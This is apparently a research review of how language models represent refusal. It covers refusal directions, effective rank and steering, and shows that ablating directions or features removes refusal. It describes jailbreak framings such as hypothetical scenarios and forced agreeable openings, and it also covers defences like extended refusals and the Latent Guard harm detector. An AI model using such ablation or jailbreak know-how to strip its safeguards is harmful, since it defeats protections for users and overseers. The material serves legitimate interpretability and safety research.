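After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at layer 32, the last layer. After direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, the rank kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because preference training leads to more diverse outputs. Their appendix supports this explanation, since the supervised targets were only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", while the preference data contained full replies. A model that has to produce one of two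 labels needs only one dimension at the end. More diverse outputs would explain the difference in the last layer, but not why the supervised model used more dimensions in the middle layers.

The largest component, which the authors call the dominant direction, predicted refusal accurately in later layers. Removing it at layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. To interpret the smaller components, the authors traced each one back to the words that contributed most to it. Their example was a jailbreak in which the user addresses ChatGPT, asks it to imagine a study of divisive ideologies and tells it to begin with a cheerful agreement. They also estimated how much each component at layer 14 contributes to the dominant direction at layer 25.

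| Component at layer 14 | Words that contribute most | Contribution to the dominant direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant) | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

Component 2 captures hypothetical framing, which works against refusal. Component 5 responds to the name ChatGPT, which is common in role-play jailbreaks, and slightly favours refusal. Component 6 matches a known type of jailbreak that combines an imaginary scenario with a demand that the model begin its reply agreeably. After its removal, the model could no longer refuse that type of jailbreak but still refused the others.

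These smaller directions track how a request is presented rather than which harm it involves. This is unsurprising because the harmful training examples were built with a handful of jailbreak techniques, and the paper warns that the model may have learned spurious cues. The method also detects only what training changed. If the original model already recognized toxic content, that knowledge would need no new direction and wouldn't appear in $W - I$. The numbers therefore reflect how this model learned to refuse more than how many dimensions it uses for harm.

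Pan and colleagues also picked the most predictive of the first 100 components in each layer. That component predicted refusal nearly as well as the usual refusal direction, though the cosine similarity between the two was near zero. They infer that the usual direction combines several safety features. That is plausible, but picking the best of 100 components raises its apparent accuracy, and near-zero similarity between two directions is normal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

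### How much extracted directions disagree

If refusal had several dimensions, different ways of extracting a direction might give different results. In one informal report on experiments with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, the cosine similarity between difference-in-means directions and probe directions was as low as 0.3. Probes trained from different random seeds also diverged. The author attributed this divergence between seeds largely to the data, about 120 examples that mostly concerned cybersecurity.

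The difference-in-means direction is much more stable. *RAS* (2026) compared directions from five sets of prompts in a Llama model and found a mean similarity of 0.94. *AnchorRep* (2026) varied the random seed, the number of prompts and the wording of the refusals used to extract a direction from Llama 3 8B, and the similarity to the original stayed at 0.94 or above. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found similarities above 0.9 except in the early and middle layers of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, where they fell as low as 0.7–0.8.

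Low cosine similarity between the directions that two methods find doesn't show that there are several dimensions. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ on average by (3, 1). Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 100 for unrelated reasons, and the second has a variance of 1. The difference-in-means estimates how the groups differ, so it points along (3, 1). The best linear probe is chosen to tell the groups apart, so it gives noisy coordinates less weight by dividing each difference by its variance, and it points along (0.03, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.34, although a single vector describes the whole difference between the groups.

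A high similarity also does not show that there is only one dimension. In the toy model with separate axes for weapons, fraud and stalking, a new sample with the same mix of requests gives the same average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). Repeating the extraction shows how precisely researchers know the average, but not how many signals contribute to it.

Two methods can also give different results because a model has redundant ways to produce refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two attribution methods to choose which of a model's weights to edit. The two sets overlapped by only 3–6%, yet editing either one made the model refuse.

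Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, extracted up to five directions from Qwen 3 reasoning models, ablated them, and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers. Ablating the difference-in-means direction alone raised this rate from 0.20 to 0.80 in the 1.7B model, but only from 0 to 0.07 in the 8B model. In the 8B model, ablating the first of Winninger's directions gave a rate of 0.20, the first three gave 0.62, and all five gave 0.73. In the 14B model, ablating all five gave only 0.19. Ablating random directions had no effect in the two larger models, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the 8B result. In the 1.7B model, it raised the rate from 0.22 to 0.45.

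The extra directions don't clearly represent refusal, however. When Winninger added them to harmless requests in the 8B model, only the first reliably produced refusals. The second worked on some requests but soon made the output incoherent, and the other three had little or no effect. Winninger couldn't say whether the asymmetry comes from an error in the implementation or from the model's real geometry. The grading is also uncertain, because the two models that judged the answers agreed only 84% of the time.

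### Training on longer or explained refusals

Most refusals in training data are short and begin similarly. If this is why one direction controls refusal, training a model on different refusals should weaken that direction's effect on refusal.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tested this on three small chat models. They used GPT-4o to write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned the models on these and 5,711 ordinary replies. They then looked for the most damaging refusal direction in each model, ablated it and asked the model 550 harmful questions. They also measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts before and after the ablation.

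| Model | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after ablation | Fall in distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 13% |

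After training on extended refusals, ablating one direction had little effect on refusal and removed less of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts than before. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that this training spreads the safety signal over many dimensions.

The direction they ablated clearly no longer controlled refusal, but their explanation is less certain. They compared the new models with the originals, not with models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals, so the additional safety training may account for part of the gain. The new replies also refuse only after the overview, so a single direction might still control refusal at that later point, where a vector computed from the end of the prompt would miss it. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, note that extended refusals spread refusal across token positions, but that the defence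 has been tested only against the usual difference-in-means attack.

Brugere and colleagues also warn that a harm score alone counts evasive or incoherent replies as safe. This matters because ablation damaged the new models more than the originals. In the Llama model with extended refusals, ablation left only 89.1% of replies coherent and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46.4 to 41.8. The original model lost no coherence and less than one point on MMLU.

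A more direct test varies only how refusals begin. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that diverse openings can raise the stable rank of refusal and weaken attacks that ablate a single vector. Stable rank is the total energy in a set of vectors divided by the energy along the strongest direction, so it is close to 1 when one direction dominates. The result supports the claim that the geometry depends on the model's outputs, because the geometry can change while the requests stay the same.

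Other training can also add refusal directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models with a method designed to do this. Each final model had four to six directions that, when added individually, reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%. Only two or three of them reduced it to below 10%, so most were much weaker than the refusal direction in an ordinary chat model.

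Explanations in the refusals used for training may also affect which features of a request lead a model to refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, with refusals that contained both parts or only one. They measured how often each model answered harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

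Trained on both parts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Trained on rationales only, it answered 71%, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. In the model trained on rationales only, the words that most influenced the start of the reply to harmless questions were relevant to the question's meaning in 78 of 79 cases. In the model trained on both parts, they were relevant in only 7 cases, and in 48 they were alarming words taken in isolation.

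The refusal wording was only part of the cause. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening, even a friendly one, seems to lead the model to associate a few surface cues with a standard reply.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training replies whose request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% after training on rationales alone. Its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. It answered fewer questions about money, but so did every other version of the model. A refusal statement can therefore become attached to one word without spreading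 to other alarming words. They measured behaviour and the influence of words, not refusal directions, so their results don't show whether such separate triggers act through the same direction.

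## Eleven kinds of refusal compared

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A text-only model can't draw a picture, and a question may leave out information the model needs to answer it. If the direction that controls refusals of harmful requests also controls these refusals, it can't represent harm alone.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026, later revised) compares eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

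### Directions for eleven sets of prompts

The eleven sets of prompts came from four existing collections. WildGuardMix supplied a general set of harmful requests, which gave the main safety direction. SorryBench supplied four narrower sets: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and advice that calls for a professional. CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, supplied five: safety concerns, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. XSTest supplied the last set, which was meant to cover over-refusal.

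For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction, usually from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They used activations from just before the reply begins, which may already reflect what the model will write. In Gemma, new samples from the same set gave nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or above.

Directions for different sets were less alike, typically with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest value was −0.06, between incomplete questions and XSTest, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The directions formed two groups, one for the seven sets that concern safety or content rules and one for the four CoCoNot sets of requests that a model can't fulfil as posed. The main safety direction had similarities of 0.51–0.73 with the rest of the safety group and 0.13–0.31 with the other group.

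A similarity of 0.5 could come from the comparison group rather than a shared component, because ten of the eleven sets took their harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose that the harmless prompts average (1, 0, 0) and two kinds of refused prompt average (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two refused averages are orthogonal, but subtracting the harmless average from each gives (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

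The XSTest set isn't a clean test of over-refusal either. According to an appendix, its direction comes from contrasting XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones, many of which resemble unsafe prompts. A test of over-refusal would instead compare harmless requests that the model refused with ones it answered. When the researchers made that comparison, the resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual direction for refusing harmful requests.

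*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found a higher similarity (0.41) in Llama 3.1 8B and a direction that varied with the task. Its over-refused prompts asked for harmless work on sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Their activations stayed close to those of answered prompts for the same task. Ablating the direction for refusing harmful requests reduced those refusals from 68% to 20% but had less effect on over-refusal.

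In the toy models of the earlier sections, subtracting answered requests from refused ones would give the same refusal axis for harmful and harmless requests. In Gemma, the direction from harmful requests and the direction from harmless ones had a similarity of only 0.28. This is evidence against a single refusal axis, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The harmful requests that a model answers may be better disguised than those it refuses, and the direction from harmful requests would then also reflect the disguise.

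### Steering and the trade-off with over-refusal

The researchers compared the directions' effects on a test set of 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, and added each direction at several strengths.

At the highest strength, Gemma refused 98–100% of the harmful prompts and 88–100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. They conclude that all the directions act as a single control that raises refusal and over-refusal together.

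The directions behaved less alike at lower strengths. At 60% of the maximum strength, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse every prompt, while the direction for incomplete questions made it refuse 94% of the harmful prompts but only 47% of the harmless ones. An appendix describes the directions' effects as distinguishable at moderate strength and converging to near-identical results at high strength.

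Very different directions can each make a model refuse everything if the multiplier is large enough. The earlier toy model refuses above one half on its refusal axis. A direction with a component of 0.7 along that axis makes it refuse a harmless request once the multiplier exceeds 0.71, while a direction with a component of 0.2 needs a multiplier above 2.5.

The trade-off also follows from the method. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so it pushes both harmless and harmful requests towards the threshold. A moderate push can still be selective if the harmful requests start closer to the threshold.

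The directions differed more visibly in how they made the model refuse. The researchers asked steered models how to steal money from an old lady. The direction for incomplete questions produced a reply that expressed confusion and contained a request for more context. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced a reply with an emphasis on an AI having no feelings and being unable to act in the world. The direction for professional advice produced a refusal on legal and ethical grounds that included "I am not a lawyer".

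These styles could come from the topics of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite prompts to keep the same topic but call for a different kind of refusal. They recomputed the directions from the rewritten prompts and used the new directions to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests.

Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities or identity from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety raised the number of safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. The other two rewrites had no effect or a slightly negative one. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only the first of the six changes was large. The baseline was also the unsteered model, so the test doesn't show how much of each change came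 from rewriting the prompts.

### Why two ablation results seem to conflict

The researchers gathered requests from both groups, ablated one direction at a time and measured the share of refusals that became answers. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety set (WildGuardMix) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| XSTest | 91.8% | 39.8% | 1.3% |
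| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Professional advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| "Curated-32" | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Mix of all eleven, mean of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| "Crisp", mean of five samples | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| "Crisp", best sample by model | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

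A direction built from all eleven kinds of refusal removed between 35.0% and 45.8% of refusals on average. In Qwen, the result varied from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on which prompts were in the sample. The revised paper's main table lists higher figures for this direction (87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma), but according to the appendices, those figures belong to other directions. Qwen's comes from Curated-32, a selection of prompts from WildGuardMix alone, and those for Llama and Gemma come from the best of five samples made with a recipe called Crisp. The table's figures are therefore not evidence that each kind contributes something the others lack.

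The choice of prompts therefore matters more than the number of kinds. Curated-32 and the main safety direction both come from WildGuardMix, yet in Qwen one removed 87.1% of refusals and the other 12.5%. The XSTest direction, from a single set, removed more refusals in Qwen than any mixture did. XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts use similar words, so the contrast between them may contain less irrelevant information about topic, but this wouldn't explain why the direction failed in Gemma.

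The low figures in Gemma also don't show that each direction controls only its own kind of refusal, because a direction that has no effect on its own kind of request can't provide evidence about whether different kinds share a mechanism. Ablating the direction for professional advice removed no refusals in a pool that combined the different kinds, so it failed on advice requests too. Arditi and colleagues searched many layers and tokens for an effective vector, whereas this experiment used one layer and one token for every direction in a given model.

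The figures for Llama are probably too high. The researchers tested it on requests that Qwen had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them even without ablation.

Elsewhere the paper reports that ablating the safety direction removes most safety-style refusals. Gemma refused all the harmful prompts before the ablation. Afterwards, it refused 0–15% of those in each of the seven safety sets, compared with 34–45% in each of the other four. This seems to contradict the 1.8% in the table.

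The two results are compatible if the experiments used different directions. The paper calls the direction in the second experiment "safety-derived" but doesn't name it. That direction removed about 95% of refusals in Gemma and 94% in Qwen, averaged over the seven safety sets. In the first experiment, Curated-32 removed 95.7% and 92.4% of refusals in the safety group, while the main safety direction removed only 2.5% and 7.6%. The unnamed direction was therefore probably Curated-32. The match is looser in Llama, where the unnamed direction removed 84% and Curated-32 removed 64.5%, but the two experiments selected their prompts differently.

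The researchers infer from the remaining refusals that additional directions control refusal of requests outside the safety group, but some of these refusals have a simpler explanation. A model asked to transcribe a missing recording can't comply even if nothing makes it refuse. The classifier that scored the replies also counted some requests for clarification as refusals. For example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. The human annotators disagreed about this case, but the classifier called it a refusal.

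### A shared core of features and a specialized tail

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared by the eleven kinds of refusal. The autoencoders had 16,384 features each and covered layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma. For each set, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Averaging the directions of the top features gave a new steering vector. Adding this vector raised refusal and over-refusal together, as before. Random features had much weaker effects.

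They then compared the top 1,000 features from each set. In the February version of the paper, 591 features at layer 9 appeared in all eleven lists, as did 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31. The revised version gives 878, 893 and 882. These higher numbers can't be right if the paper's pairwise comparisons are correct, because a feature in all eleven lists must be in any two of them, and the smallest overlaps between two lists were 787, 767 and 731.

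Two random lists of 1,000 features would share only about 61, so even the lower overlaps are far above chance. The paper describes a reusable core of refusal features and a long tail of features tied to particular domains or styles. The core shrank in deeper layers, while the number of features in at least one list rose from about 1,400 to 1,580. If separate signals simply converged on one refusal output, one would expect the lists to share more features in later layers.

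The core may be less important than its size suggests. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) used an autoencoder of about the same size for layer 20 of this model, with only about 91 features active at a time. At that rate, the features in a list of 1,000 are each active on at most about 9% of prompts, on average. Many of the shared features must therefore be rare, and their presence in every list doesn't show that they help to produce refusals. The shared pool of harmless prompts could also make the lists more alike.

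To interpret the features, the researchers gave GPT-4 the prompts that activated each one most strongly. Some core features received labels related to harm, such as "Prohibited/illicit content", but others received labels such as "Impossible knowledge requests". The tail included features for ridicule, crime instructions, drawing and audio transcription.

GPT-4 labelled some features differently depending on the set of prompts. On the combined data, it labelled one feature as detecting requests with missing input. On the crime set, the same feature's label was malware and doxxing requests, and on the set for missing abilities it was requests to translate attached media. The feature may represent something these requests share, such as being likely to get a refusal, or GPT-4 may have described whatever each set contained. In either case, a feature that is active on malware requests isn't necessarily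 a harm feature.

### Harmful and self-referential requests in Gemma

Khindkar and Povarova looked for separate mechanisms behind two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. They used harmful prompts, such as requests for instructions for making sarin, and self-referential prompts, which asked the model to reveal its system prompt, safety rules or training data. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier to separate the prompts from neutral questions, using ten prompts per group. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

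With so few prompts in a space of 3,584 dimensions, many directions would separate the groups perfectly. The paper acknowledges this and relies on interventions for its main evidence. It also tests whether the geometry depended on the shared neutral group, using a classifier trained to separate harmful from self-referential prompts directly. The classifier made no errors in cross-validation, and the neutral prompts fell between the two groups.

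For the ablation, they removed 250 autoencoder features associated with one kind of request at layer 20.

| Features removed | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of self-referential requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm-related | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference-related | 95% | 35% |

Removing either set of features mainly affected the corresponding kind of request, and removing random features had no effect. In the eleven-set study, by contrast, most single directions in Gemma had almost no effect. A set of 250 features can carry much more of the information that distinguishes one kind of request than a single direction can, which may explain the difference.

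The fall from 100% to 35% doesn't mean that the model disclosed what users asked for. A second measure separated formal refusals from deflections, in which the model changes the subject or answers a different question. For self-referential requests, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%, so only 10% of replies were neither. The change was clearer for harmful requests, with 25% of replies becoming neither. These percentages come from 20 prompts of each kind, so one reply changes them by five points.

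Khindkar and Povarova considered whether the model has separate refusal mechanisms or separate detectors that feed one mechanism. They favour separate mechanisms because the effects appeared at different depths. Removing self-reference features had some effect as early as layer 9, while removing harm-related features had almost none before layer 20.

But separate detectors could also develop at different depths. At layer 31, removing harm-related features also weakened refusals of self-referential requests. The most prominent of these features at that layer concerned apologies and warnings rather than procedures and chemicals. If both kinds of request use the same machinery to write a refusal, removing these features should weaken both kinds of refusal.

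In another experiment, the average difference between harmful and neutral prompts was added to self-referential requests. The model still refused most of them, but words and phrases such as "dangerous", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it couldn't provide information that might harm others.

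Adding the self-reference difference to harmful requests had a much smaller effect. References to being a language model rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The harm direction therefore affects both whether the model refuses and the reason it gives. As with the artificial refusals that Arditi and colleagues produced, the wording of a refusal doesn't show that the model registered the request as harmful.

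### Controls shared with refusals unrelated to harm

A request for help making a bomb and a request to transcribe a missing recording have no danger in common. If refusing them depends on the same control, that control can't be a category of danger, which favours the output claim. It could still be an abstract category, such as "requests I shouldn't fulfil". But that category would help with an unforeseen danger only if the model could recognise in some other way that the request belonged in it.

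Evidence for a shared control also comes from comparisons that don't use the same harmless prompts for every kind of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm, using matched prompts for each, and found that the two kinds shared a dominant direction. However, the representations weren't interchangeable, because those derived from safety refusals generalized better to knowledge refusals than the reverse.

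*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the comparison to ambiguous questions. It changed one part of a prompt at a time to isolate the reason for declining, and again found directions that were only partly shared.

Other evidence suggests that the safety direction doesn't control every kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary safety refusals with refusals by a model instructed to decline everything. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, ablating one direction was enough to suppress safety refusals. But ablating that direction, or a subspace of up to five dimensions built from the same prompts, did little to stop instructed refusals of harmless questions.

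This result counts against the simplest version of the output claim, in which the direction only makes the model likely to begin with an apology. Both kinds of refusal begin in similar ways, so removing such a direction should have weakened both. The result also fits the earlier finding that edited Llama 2 models still refused many requests when their system prompt told them to avoid harmful content. But Wang and colleagues ablated only the middle third of the layers, and later layers can still attend to an explicit instruction in the prompt.

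The researchers couldn't find a good control for instructed refusals either. Ablating up to five directions computed from refusing and compliant replies had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. They conclude that these refusals have a more complex geometry. The directions may also have been poorly suited to the test, because the researchers read the activations at the end of complete replies, after the model had already refused or complied.

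How many controls a model has may depend partly on how developers train it to express a refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to begin each refusal with a special token for its CoCoNot category. Suppressing one category's token mainly reduced refusals in that category, so the models could distinguish the reasons for refusing before they wrote any explanation.

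## Harmfulness and refusal read at two places in the prompt

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds and measured where they fall among a model's activations. They concluded that models represent harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal at the end of the chat template, a few tokens later.

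### Harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused

The study began with the finding that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the template tokens that follow the request. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, but the models may also have refused less because the input no longer looked like the conversations in which they learned to refuse. Still, the instruction token and the template token can both draw on the whole request, so it is useful to compare the model's internal representations at the two.

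Zhao and colleagues sorted requests without jailbreak wording into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones served as reference groups. At each layer, the researchers measured which reference group the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless ones were closer to.

| Requests | Closer group at the instruction token | Closer group at the template token |
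|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the instruction token, the exceptions grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, but at the template token they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, including every template token in Llama 2. The instruction token was the only position where both kinds of exception fell on the correct side in all the models.

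The grouping at the instruction token fits a result in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, where linear probes separated refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones in the early layers.

The grouping at the template token is harder to interpret, as the summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges. A model might represent harm at both tokens but misjudge the exceptions at the template token. It would then answer a harmful request because by then it represented the request as harmless, and the activations would look the same as if they tracked refusal.

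The researchers used the same distances to study jailbreaks. Jailbreak prompts generally fell on the "answered" side at the template token, but some were still far into the "harmful" side at the instruction token. These jailbreaks seem to weaken refusal without hiding the harm.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at the instruction token. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't show whether the two directions do different things.

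The researchers therefore devised a task in which the model should report harm with a word it would not normally use to refuse. The prompt says what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and then asks: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The model would normally refuse a harmful request, but here it should answer "Certainly". Their slides illustrate the results with two requests.

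| Request | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The second result alone could mean that the refusal direction had no effect on this type of prompt, but in the bomb example it changed "Certainly" to "No". If the direction made requests register as more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

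The harmfulness direction doesn't simply favour one word either, since adding it produces refusals after ordinary requests and "Certainly" after this question. It could still represent something close to harm, such as a sensitive topic. Belrose's proof implies that adding the direction would also raise the model's linear scores for these related concepts, and any of them might affect its answer to a question about harm.

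One reader of the authors' summary objected that "No" isn't a refusal, because it answers the question instead of declining to answer. On this view, the refusal direction didn't produce a refusal, which casts doubt on the claim that it controls refusal. The authors replied that the direction's name describes its function. They suspected that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse by producing certain words, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to produce them. They left open whether models also represent the general idea of declining to answer. If the prompt didn't demand one of two words, they expected some replies to decline and others to amount to "No".

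This reply supports the output claim. But that claim can't be the full explanation, because after researchers ablated the direction, models could still write refusals when told to.

Later attempts to repeat the test gave mixed results. In Qwen2.5 14B, Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the model's judgments. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first run reversed 23%, but in a second run that compared the harmfulness direction with random ones of the same size, it reversed none and pushed replies towards "safe". The geometric findings replicated better. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations and had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction.

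Researchers also disagree about whether a harm signal is enough to cause refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) steered models along an axis for recognizing harm while they read ambiguous text. The models adopted the harmful interpretation but didn't refuse, even when the steering was strong. Zhao and colleagues did get refusals by steering with their harmfulness direction, possibly because they derived it from harmful requests that models mostly refuse, so it may include part of the signal that leads to refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only 0.1, but adding a large enough multiple of the vector could still push a model toward refusing.

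### Harmfulness directions for different risks

Zhao and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the harmfulness direction can differ between categories of risk, while the refusal direction changes less. This favours the output claim and counts against prediction (a) of the compression claim, that different kinds of harm share a representation before the model plans its reply.

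The result doesn't rule out compression, however, because each category's direction also contains its topic. Suppose every harmful request has a strength of 1 along a shared harm axis and a strength of $t$ along an axis for its own topic, and harmless requests are at zero. The directions for fraud and weapons are then proportional to $(1, t, 0)$ and $(1, 0, t)$, with a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{1 + t^2}.$$

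If topic is as strong as harm, the similarity is 0.5. If topic is twice as strong, it is 0.2, although both categories contain the same harm signal. If refusal has a strength of 3 at the template token and topic a strength of 1, the similarity is 0.9. So a model with one shared harm axis could also have harmfulness directions that vary across categories and refusal directions that don't. Comparing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic would remove much of the topic component.

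The authors suggest that the difference between the two kinds of direction might help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area makes it behave unsafely in others. If fine-tuning mostly changes a refusal signal that all categories share, unsafe behavior would spread to other categories even if each had its own harm signal. They leave testing this to future work.

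### Latent Guard

If a harm signal remains when refusal fails, developers could use it to catch requests that the model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard for this purpose. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give its formula:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big].$$

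Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the instruction token after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the model's input, and $L$ is the number of layers. The vectors $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the average activations on harmful and harmless examples. If a layer's activation has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmful average and 0.5 with the harmless one, that layer contributes 0.1. The detector averages these differences over all layers and flags the request if the average is zero or more. It needs only 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered, and trains no weights.

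Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The two were roughly comparable on the other types of jailbreak. But in a retest on 15 models, Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard ranked reworded requests less accurately than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

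Latent Guard also kept working after an attack that fine-tuned the model to accept harmful instructions. The attack changed the model's behaviour but had little effect on the harm signal at the instruction token. This is further evidence that the signal doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

### The two directions at different depths

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32 and was lowest between layers 20 and 28, so whether the two directions look separate depends on the layer. Qwen2.5 7B had no comparable peak, and the similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network before rising at the last layer.

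Both directions came from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and only the token differed. A low similarity between them therefore doesn't show that one represents harm and the other refusal. Attention heads multiply information by a matrix as they copy it from one token to another, so a harm signal along (1, 0) at the instruction token could arrive along (0, 1) at the template token. Their cosine similarity would then be zero even though both carried the same information. The behaviour of the exceptional requests is better evidence that the two tokens hold different information.

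The layers with the clearest separation are also late in the network. Chua and colleagues focus on layer 27 in Llama, which is in the last fifth of the model. Arditi and colleagues left that fifth out of their search because a direction there might only make a particular word more likely.

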